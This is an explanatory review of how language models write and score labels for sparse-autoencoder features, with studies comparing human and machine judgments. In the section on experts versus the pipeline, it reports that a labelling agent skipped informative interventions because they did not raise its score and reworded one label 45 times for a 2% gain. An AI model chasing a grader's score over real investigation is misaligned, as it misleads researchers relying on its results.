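# Human agreement with and trust in feature labels written by language models

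## What a feature label is, and how a language model writes and scores it

A feature label is a short text that describes what one component inside a neural network responds to. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use these labels to find the few components relevant to a question. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives examples from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. One component is labeled "PHP code related to password hashing and verification using the bcrypt algorithm", and another relates to nuclear physics. Language models write most of these labels because there are far too many components for people to describe, and language models usually grade the labels too.

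### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token as it passes through the network. Early interpretability work studied single neurons, each of which contributes one number to a list, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers turned to features. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's activations that researchers study as if it stood for one thing. A direction is in effect a fixed formula for combining many neurons' numbers into one, and the feature "fires" on a token when its value there is above zero.

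Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call sparse autoencoders (SAEs) the most widely adopted way of finding features. An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, of which typically fewer than 1% are above zero. Each entry in the list is a feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few entries above zero, each of which adds its own direction to the sum. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few entries above zero, without using any information about meaning. The features therefore come out with numbers but no names, and someone has to work out afterwards that feature 9338, for example, is about password hashing.

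SAEs usually have too many features for people to label by hand. Kim and colleagues put the usual size of an SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. At a minute per feature, a person would need more than two working years to label 262,144 features and about 130 working years to label 16 million. Studies that inspect features by hand typically look at around a hundred.

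Most people who see a feature label will see it on Neuronpedia, a free, open-source public directory of features created by the engineer Johnny Lin. Visitors can search 50 million features and similar vectors, either by the wording of the label or by running their own text through a model. The site covers recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, each feature has a page with its label, its top activating examples (the passages on which it fires most strongly) and sometimes a score. Visitors can vote on a label, add their own, or type in a sentence to see whether the feature fires. When it introduced a new labelling method, Neuronpedia warned that automatic labelling often fails to describe a feature accurately. When people search by label, a wrong label brings up a feature that has little to do with the query and hides that feature from anyone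 looking for what it tracks.

### From activating examples to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced the basic procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A model writes a label, and the same or another model then tests it. OpenAI released GPT-4's labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model, and the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the procedure for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. One of their features, number 209 in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, shows how the procedure works.

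They first ran the model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of varied text and recorded where each feature fired. The passages on which a feature fires are its activating examples. Those for feature 209 mention memory buffers, buffets, the television heroine Buffy, the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon and a council that rebuffs a mayor.

Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer, the language model that writes the label. They gave it 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a concise description. The label depended on which examples the explainer read. It wrote a label about the concept of a buffer, "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another", when given the top activating examples. It wrote a longer label when given a random sample of all activating examples, covering buffers, zones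 and cushions, as well as "buff, buffs, or Buffy".

In the last step, a language model called the scorer reads the label and a fresh mixture of passages, then predicts where the feature fires. The label's score measures how well those predictions match the feature's real behaviour. On fuzzing and detection, the two tasks that Paulo and colleagues favour, the label from the top examples scored 0.80 and 0.74, and the label from the random draw scored 0.95 and 0.93.

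The second label is clearly better, but neither mentions the string of letters "buff", which most of the passages share. Kim and colleagues call this kind of failure "missed syntax", where the explainer overlooks a surface pattern such as a shared piece of a word. A label with this flaw can still score 0.95, because a scorer looking for buffers and Buffy will probably guess right about buffets too, particularly when the passages it has to reject are about unrelated subjects.

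Simulation, which Bills and colleagues used, is one of several ways to score a label. The scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token of a passage, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real strengths. This correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line. Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. It is usually run on a mix of passages weighted towards those where the feature fires most strongly.

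Detection is a simpler task than simulation. The scorer reads whole passages, five at a time in the version by Paulo and colleagues, and says whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones on which the feature fires. The two tasks catch different mistakes. A label that gives the right words but not their context can do well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection. With Llama 70B as scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate that either task costs about $600 to $700 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

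In Neuronpedia's fuzzing method, *eleuther_fuzz*, the scorer judges 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 passages that don't, with tokens marked at random. The score is the average of the share of activating passages it judges correctly and the share of non-activating passages it judges correctly, so guessing scores about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues confirmed this by assigning labels to features at random, which gave a median of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection. Their real labels had medians of about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, so a typical machine-written label scores roughly halfway between a randomly assigned label and a perfect one.

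### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier, a rule that predicts which passages the feature will fire on. Recall is the share the rule picks out of all the passages the feature fires on. Precision is the share of the picked-out passages that the feature fires on.

A common example is a neuron that Leo Gao found during the 2023 work at OpenAI. It fired at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a label that covered every "stop" got a high simulation score. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, uses a version in which a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 passages contain the word "stop" and the feature fires on 20 of them, 12 with "don't stop" and 8 with "won't stop".

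| Label | Recall | Precision among the "stop" passages | Detection score against random silent passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 20 of 20, or 100% | 20 of 100, or 20% | about 1.0 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 12 of 20, or 60% | 12 of 12, or 100% | about 0.8 |

"The word 'stop'" is too broad and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, but only the narrow label loses points in the last column, which assumes a scorer that applies each label without error. A standard test draws its silent passages at random from general text. Hardly any of them contain the word "stop", so the broad label is almost never wrong on them. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random silent passages cannot show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in a certain context. Gao and colleagues had made a similar complaint about simulation. They found that it depends disproportionately on recall,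 and they expected the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. The remedy is to test a label on near misses, such as "the bus stop" or "please stop", but this takes more work to arrange.

For someone using a feature as a detector, the same fault shows up as a miss rate, the share of passages containing the labelled content on which the feature does not fire. Under the label "the word 'stop'", this feature has a miss rate of 80%. An auditor who relied on the label would conclude that a text had no "stop" in it whenever the feature did not fire, and so would miss the word in most of the texts that contained it.

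Measured precision can also look too good, and it means little unless the reader knows what share of the test passages made the feature fire. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applies the evaluation of Paulo and colleagues to its own SAE features and reports an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64. If half of the test passages were firing ones, these figures imply that the scorer wrongly flagged about 11% of the silent passages. In ordinary text, a feature might fire on only one passage in a thousand. Among a million such passages, the same error rates would produce 640 correct flags and about 113,000 false ones, a precision of about 0.6%. This calculation is pessimistic about the label, because some of the false flags come from the scorer's errors rather than from a flaw in the label.

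### What "human agreement" can mean

When a paper reports that people agree with machine-written labels, it may mean that people who look at the same evidence write similar labels. Checking this requires human-written labels, such as those Bills and colleagues had contractors write for neurons as a baseline for GPT-4's. But similar wording is a loose standard for agreement. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) re-examined 722 hand-labelled SAE features and found only 235 distinct labels, with 101 features labelled "plural nouns". A person and a model can therefore give a feature matching labels that may fit a hundred other features equally well. The match is decent evidence that both noticed the same theme, but much weaker evidence that either has identified what this particular feature does.

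Or the paper may mean that people find the labels plausible, or convincing when read alongside some examples. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with SAE experience rated the plausibility of labels for 40 features, without seeing each other's ratings or the system's own scores. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865. The system's score agreed with one researcher's pass-or-fail verdict on 38 of the 40 features and with the other's on 37. This is high agreement about how convincing the labels are, but the sample is small.

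The claim can also be about predictions. A person reads a label and predicts where the feature fires, as the scorer does, and the researchers count how often the two give the same answer. *C²R* (2026) had three annotators do this for 30 features, with 450 predictions each, and found that GPT-5-mini matched them 97.3% of the time. The scores computed from the human predictions agreed much less closely with the model's, with a correlation of 0.74. These two figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. But the 97.3% is hard to interpret alone, because two raters can agree very often without sharing much judgment when one answer is far more common than the other.

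Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed share of agreement and Pe is the share to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose a human and a scorer each judge the same 100 passages. Each marks 10 as firing, and they share 5 of those, so each marks 5 that the other doesn't and neither marks the remaining 85. They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 passages, so Po is 0.90. By chance alone, both would mark a passage as firing with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so Pe is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Each rater marks only half of the passages that the other marks,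 and kappa reflects this much better than the 90% agreement does.

Kappa also depends on how many passages the raters mark. If the two raters had each marked 50 passages and shared 45, they would again agree on 90 out of 100, but Pe would be 0.5 and kappa 0.8. Percentage agreement and kappa can therefore rank two studies in opposite orders. *From Input to Output* also reports that its researchers agreed only 70.0% of the time when sorting features into categories, with a kappa of 0.576. The formula implies that chance would have given them about 29% agreement, so their 70% was a better result than the 90% in the first example, where kappa was 0.44. There is no agreed threshold for a good kappa, and the verbal scales on which 0.44 counts as "moderate" are conventions.

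### Plausible and faithful

All of these measures compare people with people or people with models, so they don't test whether a label is true of the feature. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an interpretation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. It calls conflating the two dangerous and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case, presumably because nothing about it prompts people to check it.

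A label for a single feature can be held to a more exact standard. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats a label as a claim with two possible parts. The first is that the neuron fires on all inputs that refer to the named concept and on no others, which requires perfect recall and precision. The second, causal part is that the neuron carries the concept in the model's computation, so intervening on the neuron by changing its value should change the model's output accordingly. A label is faithful if it correctly describes what the feature does across all inputs and, where it makes a causal claim, the feature's effect on the model.

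People can agree with a label that is not faithful to its feature, as the "stop" feature shows. A reader who skims a page of top activating examples might write "the word 'stop'", just as the explainer did. A colleague might look at the same page and find the label convincing, since every highlighted word is "stop". A third person might use the label to predict firing on new passages and give exactly the scorer's answers. Even with every kind of human agreement, the label is still wrong about 80 of every 100 passages that contain the word. The matching predictions show that the scorer applies labels the way a person would, but they are not evidence about the feature.

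A label based only on the passages that activate a feature can miss the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score is 0.6, not far above guessing. Two people who judged only those passages might well agree that the feature is noise.

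*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a label as a hypothesis about a feature and grades the evidence for it. Selected activating examples alone count as weak evidence. Correct predictions on unseen passages, including both passages where the feature fires and passages where it doesn't, count as moderate. Anything stronger requires hard negatives, counterexamples and a demonstration that the label separates the feature from similar ones. On that scale, a person who approves a label after reading it beside the feature's top examples has only weak evidence for it, even if many others agree. People can supply better evidence, but only by looking at passages the explainer did not choose, including some where the feature should fire according to the label but does not.

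## Comparisons of labels written by people and by language models

Since 2023, several research teams have had people and language models label the same neurons or features, then had one judge evaluate both sets of labels. Human contractors did better than GPT-4 in the first of these comparisons, but models have done better in most later ones. However, the judge has usually been a language model, and a 2026 study in which experts did much worse than models suggests that the choice of judge can determine which side does better.

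### Contests from 2023 and 2024

Bills and colleagues used simulation to score their contractors' and GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons, and the contractors' labels scored higher. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that even GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people, but did not give the size of the gap. GPT-4's labels averaged only about 0.15 across the whole network, and Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), who reused the data in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, report that the human labels also scored low. No short label, whether written by a person or a model, fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

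Bills and colleagues also worried that a label might help the scorer in ways that no person could follow, so they checked whether people prefer the labels with higher scores. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that people did prefer those labels, and that GPT-4 had not yet matched people as a scorer.

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, used people only to judge labels. They compared five ways of showing activating examples to the explainer. The original format from Bills and colleagues lists every token with its activation strength, while a simpler one, called Summary, gives the plain text followed by the most strongly activating tokens. Five of the paper's authors rated the labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced each one. Each rater judged one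 neuron from each of the network's 48 layers, for a total of 240 evaluations per explainer. They rated the labels themselves because they thought the task needed too much care and expertise for crowdworkers.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, the raters gave those from the Summary format an average of 4.31 and those from the original format an average of 3.49. In an example on the project page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning*, they gave 1.4 to the label from the original format, "words related to financial markets and economic conditions", and 4.8 to the label from the Summary format, "prepositions, specifically the preposition 'to'".

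With GPT-4 as the explainer, the format made no significant difference, and all five versions had average ratings between 4.27 and 4.40. The two explainers differed much less in simulation scores, which came from a GPT-3.5 model, than in people's ratings. Under the original format, people rated GPT-4's labels almost a point above GPT-3.5's (4.37 against 3.49), but the simulation scores on neurons of the same kind were 0.23 for GPT-4 and 0.24 for GPT-3.5. This comparison is rough because the raters never saw the two explainers' labels side by side.

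In July 2024 EleutherAI ran a small comparison on SAE features from GPT-2. One researcher labelled 35 features and language models labelled 350, and EleutherAI found the two kinds of label similar. It also warned that people do not always write labels to score well on detection and fuzzing, and that scoring the labels people find good might require a different method.

Three months later, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, reported that machine-written labels scored higher on average than a human expert's on 100 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The team had four people write trial labels and chose the one whose labels scored consistently higher, who was also one of the paper's authors. This expert saw the same top activating examples as the explainer, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, and could run the scorer on a draft and revise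 it. The expert wrote about three labels per neuron, while the explainer wrote 25. The team took the best-scoring label from each and scored it again on new passages. The machine labels averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the machine label scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

The model had 25 attempts and the human expert had three, and Choi and colleagues found that the best score rises quickly with the first few extra attempts. They had also trained the scorer on labels from a similar explainer, which may have favored the model's phrasing. When they rescored the labels with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, the model's labels still led by 0.38 to 0.34. But the neuron fires very strongly on most of the test passages, where an overly broad label lowers the score only slightly. The team had chosen the expert because they got high scores, so the result mainly shows that the model, with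 more attempts, was better at getting high scores than the expert.

Neuronpedia began as a game in which players labelled neurons for points and an automatic scorer graded the labels. Some players had already noticed that the best label did not always get the highest score. One described a top-scoring label as "accurate by overgeneralizing", and another complained about "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". These are only remarks from a game, and the players had an obvious interest in how labels were scored.

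### Experts against the standard pipeline on Gemma-2-2B

In 2026 Parkhamchuk and Payne produced much better evidence for the players' complaint, although their aim was to improve on Delphi, EleutherAI's software for labelling and scoring features, which they call the current standard. They used one SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 20 of the small model Gemma-2-2B. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, both wrote and scored the labels.

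An initial manual review compared Delphi's labels for the first 50 features with labels that people had written for the same features. Under the review's criteria, a good label covers most of the feature's activations, takes one or two brief sentences, holds up against edge cases, has clear boundaries and mentions any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of Delphi's 50 labels (38%) failed at least one of these criteria.

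| Fault in the label | Number of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope too broad or too narrow | 7 | Feature 20: long lists of tokens that miss a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Output feature described as an input feature | 7 | Feature 11: a description of the input, when the feature anticipates a next word related to applications |
| False | 2 | Feature 36: "short substrings", when the feature fires on tokens ending in "u" |
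| Unclear or too long | 3 | Feature 44: 89 words for a pattern that 14 words can describe |

The 38% is the share of labels that failed a demanding standard, and only two labels were false outright. The three unreadable labels were technically correct, and a label that describes an output feature by its inputs may correctly describe where the feature fires but miss what it does. The sample is also small. If the first 50 features are as good as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 52%. That interval applies only to this SAE and this explainer, as judged by the team that wrote the criteria.

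To fix these faults, Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, a language model that can run its own experiments. It could write passages to test a guess, look at weaker activations, and raise or lower the feature inside Gemma to see how the output changed. Running the agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. For comparison, they asked interpretability researchers to label features using Neuronpedia, which also let them test their own text and intervene on the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne then used Delphi's scoring methods to grade all three sets of labels on 27 features.

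| Measure | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three scores | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won, out of 27 | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The embedding score measures how close a label is in meaning to each passage, without asking a language model to apply the label as a rule. Experts with a full set of tools did only slightly better than chance on detection and fuzzing, where guessing scores about 50%. Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary compares the experts' 58% with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58% is a detection score and the other two are averages. The experts were 16 points behind Delphi on the average of all three scores and 27 points behind on detection alone.

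### Why "so far" beat a more careful label

For feature 1, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in the phrases "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That label scored 59%.

The expert's label covers everything that Delphi's does, plus the phrases "thus far" and "to date". A scorer who applies it correctly will pick out every passage that contains "so far", so it cannot do worse than Delphi's label on passages where the feature fires. It can do worse only on passages that contain "thus far" or "to date" but where the feature does not fire. If the test had 100 passages where the feature fires and 100 where it does not, the scorer would get 195 right with Delphi's label and 118 with the expert's. The label could account for this difference only if about 77 of the 100 passages where the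 feature does not fire contained "thus far" or "to date", and both phrases are rare in ordinary text. Nearly all of the difference must have come from the scorer's failure to apply the label.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's explanation is that qualifications confuse the scorer. "So far" is a rule that a model can easily check. The expert's sentence lists three phrases and specifies which word in each activates the feature. That detail is useless in detection, which tests whole passages. It should help in fuzzing, but the experts' labels did no better there overall.

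The expert's label for feature 11 scored low for a different reason. It said that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications, and it scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. A label about the next word does little to help the scorer find where the feature fires, so even a correct one is likely to score near 50%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined anticipate what comes next, and they found that every automated method mislabelled these features.

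The scoring also affected the machine labels. Intervening on features is the best way to find out what an output feature does, but the agent rarely intervened because the results did not raise its score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's in style. It reworded one feature's label 45 times in a row for a 2% gain, without investigating any further. A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several labelling strategies and keeping the label that scored highest.

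### Whether the experts were wrong

The experts may also have lost because their labels were bad. Parkhamchuk and Payne call the human labels better, but the experts wrote them to meet the team's five criteria, and the team then judged them by the same criteria without an outside check. Experts disagree with one another about labels, and their published descriptions can be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an attention head, a component that selects which earlier tokens the model draws information from. An earlier study had described it as a "previous-token head". On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head gave the most attention to the previous token only 42% of the time.

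The scores for feature 7 are harder to explain by confusion alone. The expert's label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A label that merely confused the scorer should score around 50%, which is chance. Scores this far below chance suggest that the label led the scorer to pick the wrong passages, unless the test had many more firing passages than silent ones and the scorer rejected nearly all of them. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label was accurate when they tested it by hand, but they do not say how many passages they tried.

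Even a correct label can be of little use if readers cannot apply it, and language models are not alone in preferring simple labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which uses crowdworkers to judge descriptions of neurons, warns that they might favour simple descriptions over complex ones that need specialist knowledge. The short label "so far" may well serve someone searching a directory of features better than a full account of the exceptions would, but not an auditor who wants to know whether a text contains "to date".

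Some of the results suggest that the experts did not simply misunderstand the features. They were only 1.6 points behind Delphi on the embedding score, and labels about the wrong subject should have lost more. This is weak evidence, because the embedding score compares overall meaning and cannot distinguish a precise label from a crude one. Parkhamchuk and Payne also grouped the features by how much of their activation came from a single token. On the five features where one token accounted for at least half, which should be the easiest to label, the experts averaged 70.0% and Delphi 89.5%. On the five features whose activation was most spread out across tokens, the experts averaged 59.5% and Delphi 76.2%. The gap was slightly narrower on these features, but it should have been wider if difficult features had caused the experts' mistakes.

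It is still odd that a model as capable as Claude Haiku 4.5 did so badly with a label that contains the words "so far". A fault in how the human labels reached the scorer could also produce this result. Running a second scorer, or asking a person to apply the same labels to the same passages, would have been an easy way to check.

Parkhamchuk and Payne instead take the experts' low scores as weak evidence that the quality of the SAE's features limits the scores, because many features may have no clean one-sentence description. But such a limit should bring all three methods close together just below it, and the experts scored far below the other two. Better evidence for a limit is that the best average score by any method fell from 91.6% on the features dominated by one token to 76.7% on the most scattered ones.

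The study covers 27 features and one scorer, so it cannot establish that experts write better labels than Delphi. The "so far" case does show that a more complete label can get a much lower detection score than a cruder one for reasons unrelated to the feature.

### Other judges and known answers

Language models and people can also disagree about which features are valid. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), the language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking and a panel of three psychologists each judged the validity of 723 candidate features. The model accepted 286, the psychologists accepted 138, and both accepted 103. The model accepted about three quarters of the features that the psychologists did, but the psychologists rejected 183 of its 286 choices. These counts give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.31. The study compared only judgments of validity, and neither the model nor the psychologists wrote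 competing labels.

Atkinson and Feucht describe a test of MAIA, an agent that labels neurons in image models by running experiments on them. MAIA's developers built artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew. MAIA and people with the same tools then labelled these neurons. Human judges slightly preferred MAIA's labels to those written by people, and clearly preferred MAIA's labels to those from an older method that works in a single step.

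When researchers fix the correct label in advance, as MAIA's developers did, a comparison of labels depends less on the judge's taste. Bills and colleagues made a set of "neuron puzzles", which are invented activation patterns with a chosen meaning. Lee and colleagues tried their formats on 19 of these puzzles and measured how similar each label was to the correct answer, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. GPT-4's labels averaged between 0.856 and 0.866, and GPT-3.5's between 0.841 and 0.852. On the same scale, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's labels for randomly chosen real neurons had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.85, although most such neurons have no good label, so the measure barely distinguishes a correct label from a poor one.

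Atkinson and Feucht also report on SASC, a method that summarises the short phrases that a component responds to most strongly. Its developers tested it on artificial components, each built to respond to a known description, and it recovered 88% of them. This fell to about 67% when they restricted the text available to it or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that even these results overstate its accuracy, because the text came from the same dataset as the correct answers. SASC's labels for real features from BERT, an older language model, also scored higher than human labels when judged by SASC's own scoring method.

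*FIND* (2023) is a larger benchmark of this type. It consists of functions that resemble parts of a trained network, each with a description of what it does, and language models have to work out the description from the function's behaviour. The models' descriptions captured the overall behaviour but missed local details. If the expert was right about feature 1, Delphi's label for it has the same fault, since it gives the main phrase but leaves out "thus far" and "to date". The benchmark can reveal such omissions because its developers know what each function does on every input. But every function in *FIND* was designed to have an accurate description, and many real features may not have one, so success on the benchmark would not guarantee success at labelling an SAE's features.

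For real networks, published findings are the closest available substitute for known correct labels. Haklay and colleagues used descriptions of network components from six earlier analyses to test an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, and GPT-5 matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but it did no better than a single request to the same model that included all the evidence. They also found that the published descriptions were an unreliable standard, because some did not fit the components, as with the "previous-token head", and Claude showed signs of having memorised the findings for at least one of the tasks. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) is more hopeful about agents, and suggests that some features seem impossible to explain only because people and models usually get a single attempt.

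## Studies in which people repeat or check the scoring model's judgments

Language models do most of the scoring of feature labels, so several teams have checked a model's judgments by having people judge the same material. In three of the five studies in the table below, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In the clearest exception, a model accepted twice as many features as a panel of psychologists did.

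Each study set a different task. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), Paulo and Belrose had people and models find the odd one out among five passages. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, had them predict which passages activate a feature. Raters in *From Input to Output* judged whether an account of a feature was convincing. The other two studies steered features, raising or lowering them inside a language model while it wrote. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, asked whether the resulting text showed a particular effect, and psychologists in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* decided whether steering a feature changed the model's apparent personality.

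In the table, r is the Pearson correlation between two sets of scores for the same features, and κ is kappa.

| Study | What people and models judged | Features | Human raters | Model and people | People and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Which of five passages does not belong | 56 (40 for two people) | The authors | r = 0.64 to 0.84, depending on the model | r = 0.87 |
| Jin and colleagues | Whether a feature fires on a passage | 30 | Three annotators from a university | 97.3% of predictions; r = 0.74 | Not given |
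| *From Input to Output* | Whether an account of a feature is convincing | 40 | Two of the authors | 38 and 37 of 40 pass decisions | 92.5% of pass decisions; κ = 0.83 |
| Danilov and colleagues | Whether a steered text shows a described effect | 25 (191 texts) | Two annotators | 92% of texts | 93% of texts; κ = 0.85 |
| *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* | Whether steering a feature changes a personality trait | 723 | Three psychologists | κ of about 0.31, worked out below from the published counts | κ = 0.74 |

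### Finding the passage that does not belong

Paulo and Belrose wanted to measure whether a feature makes sense to people without using a written label. They trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Each question contained four passages on which a feature fires with similar strength and one "intruder" on which it does not fire. They highlighted the firing tokens in the four passages and about as many random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing would identify the intruder 20% of the time.

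The authors took the test themselves and were right 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Their average rose to 78% on the passages where features fire most strongly, so a person who looks only at those passages will think features are clearer than they are overall.

Paulo and Belrose then gave the test to five language models and compared each model's accuracy on each feature with human accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated most closely with the human scores, at 0.84. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest correlation, 0.64, but it could barely do the task and was right only 27% of the time. People mostly scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that models are not succeeding by finding convoluted patterns that people cannot see.

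The correlation of 0.87 between two people is less certain, since each answered only three to five questions per feature. If someone is right 65% of the time, their score on four questions has a standard error of about 24 percentage points. With that much noise, 0.87 is surprisingly high unless both people answered the same questions. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

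These results apply only partly to the scoring of labels. Across the 56 features, human scores on the odd-one-out test had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. Models' scores on the same test had similar correlations, 0.74 and 0.59, so most of the disagreement comes from the change of task rather than from replacing the person with a model. Fuzzing and detection both depend on a label, so a feature whose pattern people can easily see can still score low if its label is poor.

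Earlier work often compared human and model judgments only on average. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced a new type of SAE and compared it with two others, using both blinded human ratings and automated scoring. Features from all three types were similarly interpretable by both measures. But human and automated ratings can match on average and still differ on most individual features, so comparing them feature by feature is a harder test for the model.

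### Predicting where a feature fires

Jin and colleagues recruited three annotators to repeat the whole labelling procedure. For each of 30 features, each annotator read the same activating examples as the explainer and wrote their own one-sentence label. They then used that label to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the feature, while GPT-5-mini made its predictions from the machine-written label. Each annotator made 450 predictions, and the published percentages imply that the three disagreed with the model on 10, 15 and 11 of them.

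This agreement is high even after allowing for chance. Jin and colleagues do not give the counts needed to calculate an exact kappa. If the people and the model each labelled a third of the passages "fires", 97.3% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.94. If they each labelled only a tenth that way, kappa would still be 0.85.

The lower correlation of 0.74 is probably due to the short test. A feature's score is the share of its 15 predictions that are correct, and GPT-5-mini averaged about 92% on the two types of SAE that supplied the 30 features. A typical feature therefore scores about 14 out of 15, and one changed prediction can move it far up or down the ranking. Two of the annotators disagreed with the model almost equally often, 10 and 11 times, but their scores correlated with the model's at 0.74 and 0.86. A test of 15 passages can separate good labels from bad ones, but it is too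 short to rank the good ones reliably.

Jin and colleagues also rescored their labels with GPT-5. Its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of SAE. The annotators' scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.63 to 0.86, so GPT-5-mini's scores were somewhat closer to GPT-5's than to people's.

### Judging what a feature does

In *From Input to Output*, two raters evaluated explanations of how the text that activates a feature is connected to the words the feature promotes. For example, one feature activates on mentions of tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the explanations and scored each connection from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The raters used the same scale and pass mark, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the model's scores.

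A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rescored the accounts using the same evidence and rules, and agreed with DeepSeek on 80.4% of pass decisions, compared with 95% and 92.5% for the human raters. The choice of features may explain much of the difference. The researchers picked the 40 features for the human raters to cover low, middle and high scores. GPT-5.6 Sol rescored accounts from a pool of 250 features, and DeepSeek had given almost two thirds of that pool exactly 4, the lowest passing score. A small difference in strictness can reverse many decisions in such a pool. The human sample is also small, and 37 matches out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 97%.

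Danilov and colleagues studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google, represents its usual assistant character and the characters it plays. They steered each feature up and down on 12 prompts and collected 72 texts. Qwen 3.7 Max then described the most coherent effect in each group of texts and listed the texts that showed it. To check these lists, a person who had not seen Qwen's verdicts read 191 texts alongside Qwen's description of the effect and an unsteered text for comparison.

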